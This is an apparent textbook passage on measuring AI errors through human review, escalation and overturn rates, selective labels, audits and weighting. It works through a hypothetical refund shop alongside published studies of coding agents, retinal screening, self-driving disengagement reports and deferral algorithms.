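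To run the check, the analyst writes a short definition of each cluster and does not change it. The next month, two people separately sort the new reasons into those clusters. If they disagree about which cases belong in a cluster, or many cases fit none, the clusters need more work. Fixing the suspected fault is a stronger test. If the assistant was ignoring delivery dates, making it check them should shrink that cluster and leave the others roughly the same size.

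### Reading the two rates together

A family's escalation rate and overturn rate both depend on the system and the deferral rule, so either rate alone is hard to interpret. Each rate can be high or low, and each of the four combinations has an obvious interpretation and at least one alternative.

| Escalation rate | Overturn rate | Obvious reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The system often fails at this work, and the confidence signal picks up many of the failures | A temporary fault, such as a lost connection to the order records |
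| High | Low | The deferral rule sends too many sound outputs to people | A fixed rule escalates costly cases on purpose, or reviewers approve too readily |
| Low | High | The signal picks out a few bad cases from generally sound work | The cut-off is too low, and the system releases many similar errors |
| Low | Low | The system finds the work easy | The system is confidently wrong, so its errors never reach the queue |

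A low escalation rate with a high overturn rate is probably the hardest pattern to interpret, since the two explanations call for opposite responses. Cases near the cut-off can help show which explanation is right. If reviewers overturn 30% of the escalated drafts that scored just below the cut-off for release, the drafts that scored just above it and went out unreviewed are probably often wrong too. If the overturn rate falls to a few per cent near the cut-off, the rule catches most of the errors the signal can detect. Cases near the cut-off are also useful when a family looks over-escalated, because changing the cut-off affects only borderline drafts, while the family's average overturn rate also includes hopeless ones.

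An overturn rate is high or low only relative to a reference point. The simplest option is to compare families with each other. A firmer reference point is the overturn rate at which reviews pay for themselves, which is 8% for the shop.

### What the refund log suggests

Escalation and overturn rates are both clearly high for damaged goods. The shop escalates 30% of these requests, and reviewers overturn 40% of the drafts they see. The 900 reviews cost 3,600 euros and, if the verdicts are right, prevented wrong decisions worth 18,000 euros. Based on the log alone, the assistant seems to have trouble with photos.

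Disputed subscriptions have the highest escalation rate, 35%, but an overturn rate of only 14.3%. The reviewer changed nothing in 600 of the 700 reviews, so this family looks over-escalated. Reviewing it still saved money overall, because the reviews cost 2,800 euros and prevented errors worth 5,000. The shop might save more by sending some of the drafts out unreviewed. If the 350 drafts with the higher scores contain fewer than 28 of the 100 overturns, reviewing that half costs more than it saves. The analyst should also look up why each case was escalated. If a fixed rule sends every large recurring charge to a person, the shop should expect a low overturn rate, which would have nothing to do with the confidence signal.

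Lost parcels have low rates on both counts, 8% and 10%, and look easy.

This reading is provisional because it assumes the reviewers were right about the 2,000 requests they saw and includes no evidence about the 8,000 they didn't see. If the system got 1% of the released lost-parcel requests wrong, that would add 46 errors, more than the 40 that reviewers caught in that family.

### Why people and agents stop

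For a refund request, the reviewer gives one verdict on one draft. An agent that works for an hour may stop several times, and its user may interrupt it several more times, so the analyst first has to decide which of these events count as failures. Anthropic's study helps because it classified why the agent stopped and why users interrupted it, using 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026.

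| Why Claude stopped | Share of its stops | Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
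| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Few of the agent's own stops are evidence that it couldn't do the work. It may stop, for example, because a choice between two sound approaches belongs to the user, however capable the agent is. Among the interruptions, only the top row resembles an overturn, and it includes both corrections and added context. When a user corrects a mistake, the agent has failed, and an operator would fix that with a better model or better instructions. Added context may only be something the agent had no way of knowing, which the operator would address by giving it better access to information.

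The five listed reasons for Claude's stops account for 92% of them, but the five listed for interruptions account for only 68%. The remaining interruptions could include more corrections.

All these figures are shares of stops, so they don't show how often failures occur per turn. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If both groups had the same mix of reasons, they supplied context or a correction in roughly 1.6% and 2.9% of turns, respectively. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic did not publish the reasons separately for each group.

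Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, but by about their 750th session they also let it run without manual approval twice as often as newcomers did. The extra interruptions therefore don't show that the agent served them worse. Anthropic offers other explanations besides the change in how people supervise. Claude Code asks for approval of every action until the user changes the setting, so newcomers begin with a style of supervision that leaves little to interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. Comparing users by experience therefore partly compares different kinds of work, a problem that task families are meant to solve.

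When Anthropic grouped sessions by difficulty, it found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that its questions increased faster with difficulty than users' interruptions did. This is some evidence that Claude tends to stop to ask when it is uncertain. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent plans before it acts, may affect the count.

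A fall in interventions is easier to interpret when the operator also knows how the work turned out. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the fall more likely reflects real improvement than staff no longer paying attention. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of the tasks, which makes the success rate less certain.

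The study also covered Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to run Claude in their own software. On the API, 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so human corrections may be scarcest on the work where the agent is most likely to make mistakes. The true percentages may be lower, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

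The study is limited to one company's models, and privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying sessions to check Claude's classifications. Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software, and software also accounts for nearly half of API actions. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, but in law or medicine, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Users there might interrupt less simply because they notice fewer mistakes.

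### Successes that needed help

A person who steps in at the right moment can turn a failure into a success. If the operator records only how the task ended, the agent gets credit for work it could not have finished alone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. Yet over the latest six months, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

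The hours are estimates of human working time, so a "six-hour" task may have taken the agent much less. A one-line hint counts the same as a long rescue, and a change of mind by the researcher might count too. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours work that is easy to check. It also assessed its own product with its own classifier. Still, the result tempers the post's central claim, that OpenAI now has an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines this system as working under human direction, and the intervention figure gives some sense of how much direction it needs.

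An operator deciding what to automate would learn more from the share of all attempted tasks that succeeded with no intervention. If a hypothetical agent succeeded on 70% of its tasks but needed help with 55% of those successes, it would have finished fewer than a third of its tasks alone. The refund log would have the same weakness if a reviewer could correct the amount in a draft and still mark the draft as accepted.

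### When the cause lies outside the model

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't detected early. Google developed a deep-learning system that looks for it in photographs of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the system. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses.

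Before the system was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an eye specialist, usually elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and got answers one to two weeks later. The new system could give a result in minutes, but it rejected any image below a set quality standard. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 report in MIT Technology Review, said the system rejected more than a fifth of images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting.

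Refusing a poor image is a sensible deferral rule, since a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease. But after a refusal, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw nothing wrong in the picture. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing images in the hope that the system would accept them.

The field visits pointed to a mismatch between the image quality the model required and what busy clinics could produce. An analyst with only the rejection count might have concluded instead that the model was bad at reading eyes. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that lighting varied among clinics and affected the pictures. Training the model to recognise disease better would not have fixed the lighting. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, gives rejection rates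 of 8% to 39% for images in Thailand. When rates vary that much, it makes sense to group the rejections by clinic, room and camera before blaming the model, which is impossible if the log records only "image quality".

The researchers then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, and referral was no longer automatic. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip. It also let the team see which rejections had called for a referral, which they couldn't tell under the old protocol because nobody had to assess the image before the patient was referred.

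Referral counts from the Thai screening programme also need careful interpretation. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a trial with 7,651 eligible patients, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, and 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred, for reasons including retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, low visual acuity and ungradable images. Because the total combines disease that the system found with images it could not read, it doesn't measure how often the system detected disease or how often it failed.

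### The dispute over self-driving takeovers

California tried for more than a decade to learn about self-driving cars from the moments when people took over. From 2014, companies testing these cars on its public roads had to report each "disengagement" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as the self-driving mode switching off because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required a person to take control. The reports also gave the circumstances of each disengagement and the miles driven, which came to more than 9 million in the year to November 2025.

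California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) states that the reports are not designed for comparisons across companies, such as ranking them by how far their cars travel between takeovers. Suppose two companies run identical software for 100,000 miles each. One tells its test drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 50 times. The other tells them to wait until they are sure a takeover is needed, and they do so 10 times. The first company's takeover rate is five times higher, even though the software is the same. Differences in roads also distort the comparison, because a mile on an empty suburban street and a mile in central San Francisco belong to different task families.

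California dropped its requirement for disengagement reports in April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies and other interested parties had pressed for the change, saying the old rule could lead to burdensome reporting of events unrelated to safety.

The DMV writes that the old rule required companies to report any deactivation of the self-driving mode, but the regulation covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Companies had to judge which takeovers were needed for safety, and they could reasonably have judged similar cases differently. This is probably a better explanation of why the counts were hard to compare than the presence of routine events.

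The replacement relies more on events that an outsider could define. As the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes it, companies must now report:

- each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably
- each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
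- hard braking during tests, defined by the rate of slowing, its duration and the loss of speed, on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour
- total miles travelled

The old reports covered only cars under a testing permit. Most of the new ones also cover cars in commercial service, so the state will see a larger share of the driving. Some legislators had instead wanted to extend disengagement reports to cars in commercial service. *CA AB3061*, a California bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have required this, along with reports of collisions and traffic violations.

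The DMV has a good case against using the total number of takeovers as a safety score, but a weaker one for no longer collecting precautionary takeovers. A test driver who grabs the wheel because the car is heading into the wrong lane may have caught a serious misjudgment even though nothing malfunctioned, and it is unclear whether that would count as a "system failure" under the new definition. If the car neither brakes hard nor crashes, the event might go unreported. Only a person noticed these errors, and they are among the most valuable entries in the log for learning where a system fails. The state could have kept them by asking companies to report precautionary takeovers separately, with the driver's reason for each.

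## What do review logs leave out?

The refund shop's log contains verdicts on 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests, and the assistant's confidence signal largely determined which 2,000 were reviewed. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which people learn the right answer only for cases that an earlier decision selected. The shop can use this log to estimate how often the assistant is wrong in escalated cases, but not how often it is wrong overall.

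### Anywhere from 5% to 85%

Reviewers overturned 500 drafts, but the log doesn't show how many of the 8,000 drafts released without review were wrong. If the reviewers were always right, the assistant could have made anywhere from 500 errors in 10,000 requests (5%), if all the unreviewed drafts were correct, to 8,500 (85%), if all of them were wrong.

| Task family | Errors reviewers found | Released unreviewed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
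|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lost parcels | 40 | 4,600 | 0.8% | 92.8% |
| Damaged goods | 360 | 2,100 | 12% | 82% |
| Disputed subscriptions | 100 | 1,300 | 5% | 70% |
| All requests | 500 | 8,000 | 5% | 85% |

Lost parcels looked like the assistant's easiest work, but they have the widest range because the shop reviews so few of them.

The top of the range isn't believable, since a shop that got every released decision wrong would soon hear about it, but the believable part is still very wide. If 1% of the released drafts are wrong, the shop has 80 silent errors a month, which cost 4,000 euros. If released drafts are wrong as often as escalated ones, it has 2,000, which cost 100,000 euros, and the log would look the same in both cases.

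Silent errors can outnumber the errors reviewers catch even when the deferral rule works well. An error rate of only 6.25% would put 500 errors in the shop's released drafts, and at the shop's prices, a draft with a 6.25% chance of being wrong isn't worth reviewing.

### Patients and defendants with no known outcome

Doctors faced this problem decades before AI review queues existed. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a definitive test. Because the definitive test may be invasive, they often give it only to patients whose first result was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in men below it.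 The resulting distortion in the test's measured accuracy is called verification bias.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this bias makes a test look better than it is at catching disease and worse than it is at clearing healthy people. The shop's log is an extreme case. All 500 known errors were in escalated drafts, so the deferral rule seems to catch 100% of errors, but the true share could be as low as 500 in 8,500, or 6%. All 1,500 drafts known to be correct were also escalated, so the rule seems never to release a correct draft.

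Medical researchers often failed to notice verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Robert Greenes and Colin Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It uses the proportion of patients with the disease among those who had the definitive test to estimate how many of the others have it. This works only if some patients with each result on the first test also had the definitive test. If no man below the PSA threshold had a biopsy, there is no proportion to apply to that group. The shop has the same problem with its released drafts.

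Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied the problem in machine learning, with bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, met the same problem when comparing an algorithm with judges. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve. A team that wants to know whether it can review fewer cases has only the evidence that its current deferral rule produced.

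Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around this by using differences between judges. A lenient judge's cases include outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. The shop applies one cut-off to everyone, so it can't do the same. But if it escalated more cases last spring, the verdicts from those months cover some drafts it would release today.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) tries another way of filling the gap, in a study of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Standard corrections, such as giving more weight to rarely labelled kinds of case, fail when some kinds never get a label. The paper proposes that where experienced staff almost always make the same decision, analysts should accept that decision as the right answer.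 This is reasonable if the staff are good at their jobs. It wouldn't help the shop, because its consistent decisions to release come from the software, and treating them as right would assume what the shop wants to find out.

### Why confident errors go missing

The shop has no verdicts on the drafts that scored highest, just as courts have no outcomes for the defendants whom judges thought most dangerous. If the assistant mistakes a certain kind of crack for wear with high confidence, it may do so for every lamp with that crack, and none of those errors will reach the log unless another rule escalates them.

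Such errors can be common even with a strict rule. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models answer each medical exam question 20 times, and used agreement among the answers as the confidence signal. When all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. If an operator released only unanimous answers, about one in five from the larger model and one in three from the smaller would still be wrong.

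A medical study suggests that a checker trained on reviewed cases can fail badly at finding these errors in released ones. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examined models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with an invasive test, so the researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had been tested. Given one tested patient who needed an artery reopened or bypassed and one who didn't, the models gave the first a higher score 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

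For untested patients, the researchers compared the models' scores with major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days. The models ranked a patient who had an event above one who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The probable cause is how doctors chose whom to test. They tended to test patients with normal-looking ECGs only if symptoms or blood results were worrying, and the models had no data on either. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore often had disease, so the models learned to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. Later events are an imperfect measure of missed disease, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But Schubert and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation where they knew every patient's true condition.

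The shop could make a similar mistake. Suppose drafts with a clear photo reach a reviewer only if the customer has already complained twice. Many of those drafts will be wrong, and a checker given the photos but not the complaints may learn to treat clear photos in general as a sign of error.

### How a lucky start can end review

Selective labels do more damage when an operator uses the log to adjust the deferral rule. Suppose the shop reviews ten drafts of one kind and will stop reviewing that kind if more than 92% of them are right. The assistant's true accuracy on these drafts is 85%, so releasing one costs on average 3.50 euros more than reviewing it. There is about a 20% chance that all ten are right by luck. The shop would then stop reviewing that kind and get no more verdicts that could correct its mistake. With 300 such requests a month, it would lose 1,050 euros a month with no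 record of the loss in the log.

Underestimating the assistant's accuracy does less harm than overestimating it, because the error is corrected sooner. If the true accuracy is 97% but reviewers happen to overturn two of the first ten drafts, the shop keeps reviewing, and later verdicts bring the estimate back up.

Saketos and colleagues reproduced this loop with a "greedy" rule, which treats the accuracy observed so far as the true accuracy. They measured the rule's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. In one test on maths questions, 100 runs that differed only by chance had regret ranging from 11 to 10,658, in units where one wrong answer counts as 1. In all nine combinations of model and question set, the runs that sent fewer cases to experts tended to have much higher regret.

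### Learning from reviewers who have limited time

Reviewing more cases would help, but reviewers have limited time. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that accounts for both problems. In their model, requests arrive one at a time, each with an answer and a confidence level. The system either releases the answer or adds the case to a queue for an expert. It incurs penalties for wrong answers, for reviews, and for the time cases spend waiting. The system is given the sizes of these penalties, but it can learn how accurate answers are at each confidence level only from completed reviews, so a long queue delays this evidence as well as the reply to the customer.

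The system should escalate a case when the expected cost of an error is greater than the marginal cost of a longer queue:

(1 − *h*) × *L* > *M*

Here *h* is the accuracy at this confidence level, and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. *M* is the price of a review plus the cost of the delay that one more case will cause. If reviewers always respond at once, *M* is the price of a review, and this becomes Chow's rule. If a backlog adds 6 euros in delay costs, the shop's *M* rises from 4 to 10 euros, and its threshold for escalating a draft rises from an 8% to a 20% chance of error. The shop would then escalate a smaller share of drafts on its busiest days, so its log would underrepresent drafts from those days.

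In a simulation with 50,000 requests, raising the penalty for waiting a hundredfold cut the share of cases sent to experts from 50% to 23%. Completed reviews fell from about 25,000 to 11,000, and the accuracy of the final answers fell from 91% to 81%.

To avoid the loop, the algorithm uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of *h*, roughly the lowest accuracy that is still compatible with the reviews so far. If *n* reviews have an observed accuracy of *ĥ*, it takes the smallest *q*, no higher than *ĥ*, for which

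*n* × kl(*ĥ*, *q*) ≤ ln *T* + ln ln *T*.

*T* is the number of rounds the system will run, with at most one request in each, and kl is the relative entropy, which measures how poorly a true accuracy of *q* would explain the observed one. For 10,000 requests, ten correct drafts out of ten give an estimate of only 32%. The estimate reaches 92% only after 138 correct drafts in a row, which practically never happens if the true accuracy is 85%.

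Saketos and colleagues prove that with *K* confidence levels and *T* requests, regret grows no faster than about √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many requests would bring only about ten times the regret, so the average regret per request falls. If the accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the cut-off for release, regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. To perform well whatever the true accuracies are, an algorithm must keep sending experts some cases from levels that are in fact safe, though less and less often. An operator who stops reviewing a kind of case altogether loses the guarantee of low regret.

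The researchers tested the algorithm on school maths, harder maths problems and medical exams, using the known answers in place of experts. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 questions for three of the rules they compared.

| Questions | Model | Pessimistic rule | Greedy rule | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School maths | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 426 | 256 |
| Harder maths | Qwen3-4B | 424 | 1,057 | 232 |
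| Medical exams | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| School maths | Qwen3-0.6B | 288 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Harder maths | Qwen3-0.6B | 452 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Medical exams | Qwen3-0.6B | 106 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

Pessimism is worthwhile mainly when the confidence signal is poor. In two of the maths tests, agreement was a fair guide to accuracy, and a rule that simply trusted it did better than the pessimistic rule without any learning. On the medical questions, the trusting rule had 14 to 26 times the regret of the pessimistic one. A less cautious version of the pessimistic rule did better than all three in every row.

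A short trial could favour the wrong rule. After 10,000 questions, the number of requests the shop gets in a month, the greedy rule had lower average regret than the pessimistic one in four of the nine combinations. By 50,000 questions, it had higher average regret in all nine.

The proofs assume that experts are always right and that the kinds of cases stay the same, so accuracy at each confidence level does too. Real reviewers make mistakes. If an update made the assistant less accurate at a confidence level the algorithm already treated as reliable, there would be few new reviews to reveal the decline.

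An earlier paper, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), studies the same shortage of reviewers on social platforms. It cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Its algorithm compares the expected harm of leaving a post to the AI with the number of similar posts already waiting for review. The algorithm allows the mix of posts and the number of available reviewers to vary over time, but it also assumes that reviewers judge posts correctly.

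In Lykouris and Weng's model, the AI also learns from reviews which kinds of post to remove. One verdict may show that it has been removing a whole class of harmless posts. Lykouris and Weng argue that giving uncertain posts the benefit of the doubt and reviewing them isn't enough, because that approach counts only the review's benefit for that post. They therefore add a second queue for posts chosen for what the AI would learn from their labels. It holds at most one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. A shop could copy this by reserving a little reviewer time for drafts that are worth reviewing only for what the AI would learn.

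### Late outcomes and lost customers

A log can also be incomplete because the outcome hasn't happened yet. In the child-abuse data that De-Arteaga and colleagues used, the outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days of the call. At the shop, a missing parcel may turn up weeks after the refund, or a bank may reverse a subscription charge months after the assistant refused to.

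Recent decisions can look better than they are because some errors haven't surfaced yet. Suppose banks eventually reverse 60 of the charges the assistant upholds each month, 20 of them within a month. An analyst who counts reversals in early July may find 60 for January and only 20 for June, and could mistake the difference for progress. A fair comparison follows every case for the same length of time, just as Schubert and colleagues used 30 days for every patient. A short period will still miss later reversals.

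Review logs also leave out requests that customers never submit. Suppose 200 customers with difficult subscription disputes go straight to their banks instead of using the assistant, and that reviewers would have overturned the assistant's drafts for 50 of them. Requests in that family fall from 2,000 to 1,800, and overturns fall from 100 to 50. Overturns per 100 requests therefore fall from 5 to 2.8, although the assistant hasn't improved. The range from 5% to 85% doesn't cover these customers either, because it counts only submitted requests. The shop might notice their absence if requests fell while sales held steady.

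### Do complaints fill the gap?

Customers provide a free check on released decisions, because some who get a wrong refusal write back. Their complaints are often the first sign of a confident error.

Customer complaints narrow the range of possible error rates very little. Suppose 100 customers complain about released decisions and the shop finds that 60 of them are right. The shop now knows of 560 errors, and there could be as many as 8,460, so the range moves from 5%–85% to 5.6%–84.6%. To narrow it further, the shop has to assume something about the other 7,900 released cases.

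The usual practice of treating no complaint as no error hides failures that affect people who complain less. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, studied the medical equivalent, in which researchers record patients who never had a lab test as not having the disease. If doctors test one group less often, that group looks healthier than it is. They cite evidence that doctors test women too little for cardiovascular disease, and warn that a model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women. Complaints can mislead a shop in the same way. If its assistant wrongly refuses 100 fluent writers and 100 customers who struggle with the language, and 40 of the first group complain but only 10 of the second, the second group seems to get much better service.

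Chang and Wiens replace the assumed "healthy" label for untested patients with an estimated probability of disease, which reduced bias in their experiments. But their method can't learn about patients so unlike the tested ones that doctors would never test them.

Complaints are best at revealing errors that cause a large, obvious loss to someone who knows how to appeal. They don't reveal errors that benefit the customer, so the shop will rarely hear about refunds it should have refused. They also don't reveal errors when the sum is too small to argue over, the customer can't tell that the decision was wrong, or an earlier appeal achieved nothing.

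Records that don't depend on the customer are better evidence than complaints. For lost parcels, the carrier's tracking data may later show that a parcel arrived, whether or not anyone writes in. Damaged goods have no equivalent record. If the assistant refuses to pay for a cracked lamp and the customer throws it away, the shop will learn of the error only if someone looks at the released draft, such as in a random audit.

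## How can errors in unreviewed work be measured?

The refund shop can measure its silent errors with an audit. At the end of the month, it randomly selects 5% of the released drafts in each task family, 400 in all, and reviewers decide each of those requests from scratch. At 4 euros a review, the audit costs 1,600 euros.

### What 400 audited refunds reveal

Each audited draft stands for 20 released ones, so the shop multiplies the errors it finds by 20.

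| Task family | Drafts audited | Found wrong | Estimated silent errors | Errors caught in escalated cases | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lost parcels | 230 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| Damaged goods | 105 | 2 | 40 | 360 | 90% |
| Disputed subscriptions | 65 | 6 | 120 | 100 | 45% |
| All requests | 400 | 8 | 160 | 500 | 76% |

Eight wrong drafts in 400 is 2%, but another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The 95% interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%, calculated with a method whose range contains the true rate in roughly 95 of every 100 such audits. That means 80 to 310 silent errors a month, so reviewers caught between 62% and 86% of all errors. The audit narrows the range for the assistant's overall error rate from 5%–85% to 5.8%–8.1%.

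The audit also found that, with silent errors included, the assistant gets about 13% of damaged-goods requests and 11% of disputed-subscription requests wrong, so the two are almost equally hard for it. The log alone had made damaged goods look like the assistant's weak spot and disputed subscriptions look over-escalated. Reviewers caught nine in ten of the errors on damaged goods but fewer than half of those on subscriptions.

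The difference arises because the confidence score predicts errors better for damaged goods than for disputed subscriptions. In damaged goods, 40% of the escalated drafts were wrong, compared with 1.9% of the released ones, so a low score is a good warning of a misread photo. In disputed subscriptions, 14.3% of the escalated drafts and 9.2% of the released ones were wrong, so the score barely separates wrong drafts from correct ones. Errors cost the shop an average of 4.62 euros per released subscription draft, while a review costs 4 euros. Releasing more of these drafts, which seemed reasonable from the log, would probably have lost money.

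Eight errors are too few to justify changing the review rule. Still, the two families probably differ in the share of errors caught, since the ranges, 72% to 97% for damaged goods and 29% to 64% for subscriptions, don't overlap. The lost-parcel sample of 230 contained no errors, but a true error rate of 1.6% could still produce such a sample and would mean about 75 silent errors a month.

These estimates assume that the auditors' verdicts are correct and that the audited drafts remain a random sample of the released ones. If auditors skip disputes that require a call to the bank, the drafts they do audit no longer represent the released ones.

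### Weighting each case by its chance of review

Multiplying by 20 is an example of inverse-probability weighting, in which each reviewed case counts as 1 divided by the chance it had of a review:

estimated errors = sum of *e* ÷ *π* over all reviewed cases.

Here *e* is 1 if the draft was wrong and 0 if it was right, and *π* is the case's chance of review. The shop reviews every escalated draft, so *π* is 1 and each of those 500 errors counts once. For released drafts *π* is 0.05, so each of the 8 errors counts 20 times. The total is 500 + 160, or 660.

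The method gives the right answer on average because the weight exactly offsets the chance of missing a case. A wrong draft with a 5% chance of an audit adds 20 to the estimate one time in 20 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. The same holds for any chance above zero, but a draft with no chance of an audit adds nothing even if it is wrong. If the shop exempted refunds under 10 euros from audits, it would learn nothing about errors on those refunds, however many larger ones it audited.

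Drafts don't all need the same chance of being audited. Suppose the shop audits 1% of released lost-parcel drafts, 5% of damaged-goods drafts and 20% of subscription drafts, 411 in all. If the error rates match those in the first audit, it will find about 0, 2 and 24 errors. Treating the 411 drafts as one ordinary sample would give an error rate of 6.3% and an estimate of about 500 silent errors. Weighting each error by the inverse of its audit rate (100, 20 or 5) gives an estimate of 0 + 40 + 120, or 160 again.

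This allocation narrows the 95% interval for subscriptions from 4.3%–18.7% to about 6.3%–13.4%. It makes the estimate for lost parcels much worse, because finding no errors in 46 drafts is compatible with an error rate as high as 7.7%, or about 350 silent errors.

### Letting the confidence signal guide the audit

The shop can also vary the chances within a family and audit the most doubtful released drafts more often. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, worked out how to do this without biasing the result. Their method starts from a model's prediction for every case and uses human verdicts to correct it:

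estimated errors = sum of *f* over all cases + sum of (*e* − *f*) ÷ *π* over the audited cases.

The new term, *f*, is the predicted chance that the draft is wrong. Suppose the assistant's scores give a 1% chance for each of the 1,300 released subscription drafts, which predicts 13 errors in total. For the 65 audited drafts, the predictions add up to 0.65 errors, but the auditors found 6. Multiplying the gap of 5.35 by the weight of 20 gives 107. Adding that to 13 gives 120, the same estimate as before, because the audit corrected for predictions that were far too low.

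The prediction *f* adds precision when it is higher for wrong drafts than for correct ones, because the corrections then vary less from one random draw to the next. A prediction that is the same for every draft adds none. Choosing which drafts to audit also adds precision. Zrnic and Candès prove that the best probability of auditing a draft is proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error. For a yes-or-no outcome, that size grows roughly with the square root of the draft's chance of being wrong, so a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong should be about three times as likely to be audited as one with a 1% chance.

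If every case has the same chance of review, the formula reduces to the one introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The method's confidence intervals are valid even if the predictions are bad, but bad predictions make them wide.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by multiplying the predictions by a factor, *λ*, that shrinks towards zero as they become less useful. At zero, only the human verdicts count. Suppose a second language model checks all 8,000 released drafts and flags 160 as wrong, but only 80 of those are wrong and it misses 80 others. It agrees with human reviewers 98% of the time, but so would a checker that never flagged anything, because errors are so rare. Using the model's verdicts at full strength (*λ* = 1) gives a slightly less precise estimate than 400 human verdicts alone. With *λ* at about a half, the shop could get the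 same precision as those 400 verdicts with nearly a quarter fewer audits.

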